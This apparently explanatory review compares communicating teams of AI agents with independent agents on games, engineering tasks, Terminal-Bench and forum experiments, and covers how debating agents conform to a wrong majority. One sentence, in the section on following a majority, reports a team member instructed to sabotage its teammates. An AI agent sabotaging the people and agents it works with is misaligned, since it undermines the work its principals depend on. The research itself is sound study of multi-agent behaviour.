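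The figure of 33 agents is much less certain. Single agents solved AR25 and SB26 only once each in 64 runs, so 33 runs chosen at random have a 52% chance of including the success on a given game. These two games supply about half of the independent agents' total. One more success on either game would have lowered the figure to about 26, and one fewer would have raised it to 64. The 33 agents also match the team only on average, since they do better on AR25 and SB26 but never solve LP85.

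The software also made team members wait for one another. An agent that got too far ahead could still read and write notes, but it could not make another move until its teammates caught up or dropped out. Independent agents did not have to wait. Waiting gives agents time to learn of a teammate's discovery before they use up their moves, so a team that didn't wait might gain less.

Sonnet 4.6 is now well behind the best models on this benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for recent models from Google and Anthropic. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 because it left room for improvement.

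An agent's access to its own earlier work can matter even more than access to its teammates' work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models write each game's rules as a program and test it, and reached 99% on the public games.

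### What coordination costs in tokens

Agents use tokens to read and write notes before those notes help anyone. In the games, independent agents were ahead until each agent had generated about 400,000 output tokens. By the end, a team of three had generated about 8 million tokens and a team of five about 24 million, nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents.

Communicating teams nevertheless used fewer tokens to reach a high success rate. Matching a team of three took 13 independent agents and 3.8 times as many tokens, and matching a team of five took 33 agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

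Park and colleagues also tested other ways to divide the allowance of moves on LP85 and SB26. A single agent with five times the usual allowance never finished SB26 and did far worse than the team on LP85. But five agents sharing one agent's allowance did worse than a single agent and never got past the first level of LP85, so each agent needs enough moves to discover something worth sharing.

Two other 2026 experiments compare teams with a single agent. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team that spent $300 made a graphics chip program run 2.13 times as fast, while one agent with the same model and spending made it run 1.65 times as fast. On another task, the two were almost level after $200. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) gave four agents a shared workspace for programming a robot to make toast. They scored 92.2 in 4.9 hours, while one agent that was allowed more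 practice attempts scored 63.3 in 13.7 hours. These results show that several agents can beat one, but the best of several agents working independently might have done so too.

### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues then tried two engineering problems where agents could check their scores as often as they liked. In the first, agents write a program that packs up to 10,000 small shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the fraction of the rectangle that the shapes fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases.

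| Model and time limit | Best single run | Best team run |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) |
| Opus 4.6, 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) |
| Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) |

The three-hour comparison is fair in total effort, since both sides used 60 agents. The teams had less computing power per agent, because three teammates shared as many processors as one independent agent had. But the table gives only the best run of each kind, so it does not show whether a typical team beats the best of three independent agents. Luck also played a large part, as the best three-hour team did better than both Sonnet teams that had up to 72 hours.

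The previous record was 0.894. The team that reached 0.945 did so by taking turns improving one idea. One agent proposed placing each shape where it touches as many others as possible, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message alone and made it fast enough to try every rotation. A third then also counted contact with the rectangle's walls.

In the other problem, agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 96 hours. The team of four trailed for about the first hour but finished with a program of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best of four independent agents. The smallest human-designed version that Park and colleagues knew of was 2,461 bytes.

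This result comes from a single team, but the team's final steps illustrate why the instructions tell agents to keep something different in their own work after they adopt a teammate's. One agent had a 1,993-byte program when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. It combined part of its own design with part of the better one to get 1,959 bytes, and a teammate then cut two more.

### Handing over partial progress

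Park and colleagues attribute these gains to "verified progress sharing". Suppose a problem has two stages. Agent A would need 2 hours for the first and 10 for the second, while agent B would need 9 and 3. Each would take 12 hours alone. If A gives B its first-stage solution, they finish in 2 + 3 = 5 hours.

In general, let X_ij be the time that agent i needs for stage j. The time to finish is then

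independent agents: min_i Σ_j X_ij

communicating team: Σ_j min_i X_ij.

The team never takes longer than the independent agents, because it moves to the next stage as soon as its fastest agent finishes the current one. Park and colleagues prove that, for suitable time limits, the team's chance of finishing approaches 1 as the number of stages grows, while the independent agents' chance falls exponentially towards 0.

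Suppose five agents have five hours to complete ten stages. Each stage takes an agent one hour on average, with the same chance of success at every moment. A team that communicates has a more than 99.9% chance of finishing in time, but the chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is only 15%. With 20 stages and ten hours, the chance for independent agents falls below 2%. With only one stage, communication makes no difference.

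The hidden sequence of actions described earlier has the same structure.

The model assumes that agents recognise progress, share it without using time or other resources, and then search independently again. If five agents copy one another so closely that they search like two independent agents, the team is only as fast as two.

The game results fit this explanation. Five-agent teams came within five levels of the end in 64.1% of runs, compared with 52.8% for the best of five independent agents, or 1.2 times as often. Teams solved the whole game 3.6 times as often.

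### When agents cannot check their progress

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 practical tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The official check runs only after the agents finish, and any tests available earlier may cover just part of the task. With Sonnet 4.6, one agent solved 52.5% of tasks, a communicating pair 60.7%, and the better of two independent agents 62.4%.

This is weak evidence for Park and colleagues' interpretation that communication helps less without reliable feedback. Communicating pairs solved 55 and 53 tasks in their two trials, while independent pairs solved 57 and 54. The independent pairs also had an advantage unrelated to feedback, because they produced two results and succeeded if either was correct, whereas a communicating pair produced one. Hiding the scores from some teams in the packing task would test the interpretation more directly.

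*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* compares teams of ten agents with independent agents on 12 tasks, for up to 12 hours each. All the agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. Each team shared a forum and had no assigned roles. On eight of the tasks, a team did better on average than the best of ten independent agents.

In two of the tasks, agents got no official score until the end. Teams scored lower than independent attempts on one (0.643 against 0.720) and slightly higher on the other (0.530 against 0.520). These results are only loosely consistent with the idea that checking matters.

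A third task suggests that a reliable check is not enough for communicating teams to beat independent attempts. Agents had to write a fast program for a graphics chip and could test it during the run, but almost every attempt failed and scored zero. Teams averaged 1.33, compared with 1.77 for the best of ten independent agents. With so few partial successes, the agents had little to share. Robots face a similar problem when it takes ten of them to open a door.

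### Following a wrong majority

Communication can do harm when agents have to agree on an answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four language models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Telling them which member was the expert did not solve the problem because the others still pushed for a compromise. Larger teams compromised more and did worse. Compromising also protected teams from a member instructed to sabotage them.

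Other studies point to pressure from the majority:

- Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave agents logic puzzles about people who lie or tell the truth. They found that majority pressure kept agents from correcting mistakes.
- In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), the rate at which the model Llama3-70B conformed in one test rose from 32.6% to 69.9% when the majority grew from three agents to six.
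- *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that agents that yield to the majority still represent their original premise internally. The team therefore loses information that one of its members still has.

Voting may also produce the gains that are attributed to debate. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which debating agents were no more accurate than independent ones when both groups combined their answers the same way.

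Park and colleagues argue that these teams failed because they had no verifier to tell better answers from worse ones. That may be part of the reason, but agents also followed the majority on logic puzzles, where they could have checked an answer against the puzzle's statements. Success may depend on whether something outside the discussion makes agents check.

*ExComm* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks for factual conflicts between agents, settles them with tools and sends each agent a correction. It outperformed the best competing methods by an average of 5.7% with one model and 5.0% with another. It also redirects agents whose approaches are too similar, so the checks may not account for the whole gain.

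Passing on a fact does not guarantee that teammates will act on it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that pointed to the right one. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

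### Ten teams of ten or one team of a hundred

The forum experiments also compared 100 independent agents with ten separate teams of ten and, on four tasks, with one team of 100. The ten teams beat the independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks and the single large team on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of those four tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of the 100 independent agents.

Best-of-N statistics help explain this result. As with the policy updates in large populations, the best of ten normally distributed scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred averages 2.51. In a node-classification task on a network, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5.

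| How 100 agents work | Calculation | Predicted best score | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent agents | 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

One team of 100 agents counts as a single attempt, so it gains nothing from variation between attempts and has to rely on a higher average score. But average scores fell on all four tasks when teams grew from 64 agents to 100. Copying may be one cause. In one smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes of it appearing. Splitting agents into separate teams limits how far copying can spread.

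The evidence on the largest teams is limited because they had at most two runs per task. Their forum also listed only the newest 100 posts and those an agent had not yet read, so older discoveries were harder to find. A different forum might have supported a larger team.

On three tasks, teams of ten with a manager did worse than both forum teams and independent agents at every budget, because workers had to wait for the manager. The manager was an agent that assigned the work, and the workers could communicate only through it.

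Teams also gained less with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Ten teams of ten finished clearly ahead of 100 independent agents on only two of eight tasks, partly because single agents already did well on several of the others.

Anthropic had a team of 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. Independent agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

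However, the independent agents had to search assigned parts of the code, while the team could look anywhere. About half of the team's discoveries lay outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, Anthropic found that the cost per flaw was similar for both groups, so much of the team's advantage may have come from its freedom to choose where to search. The two groups found only 12 of the same flaws, and the independent agents found nine that the team's much larger search missed.
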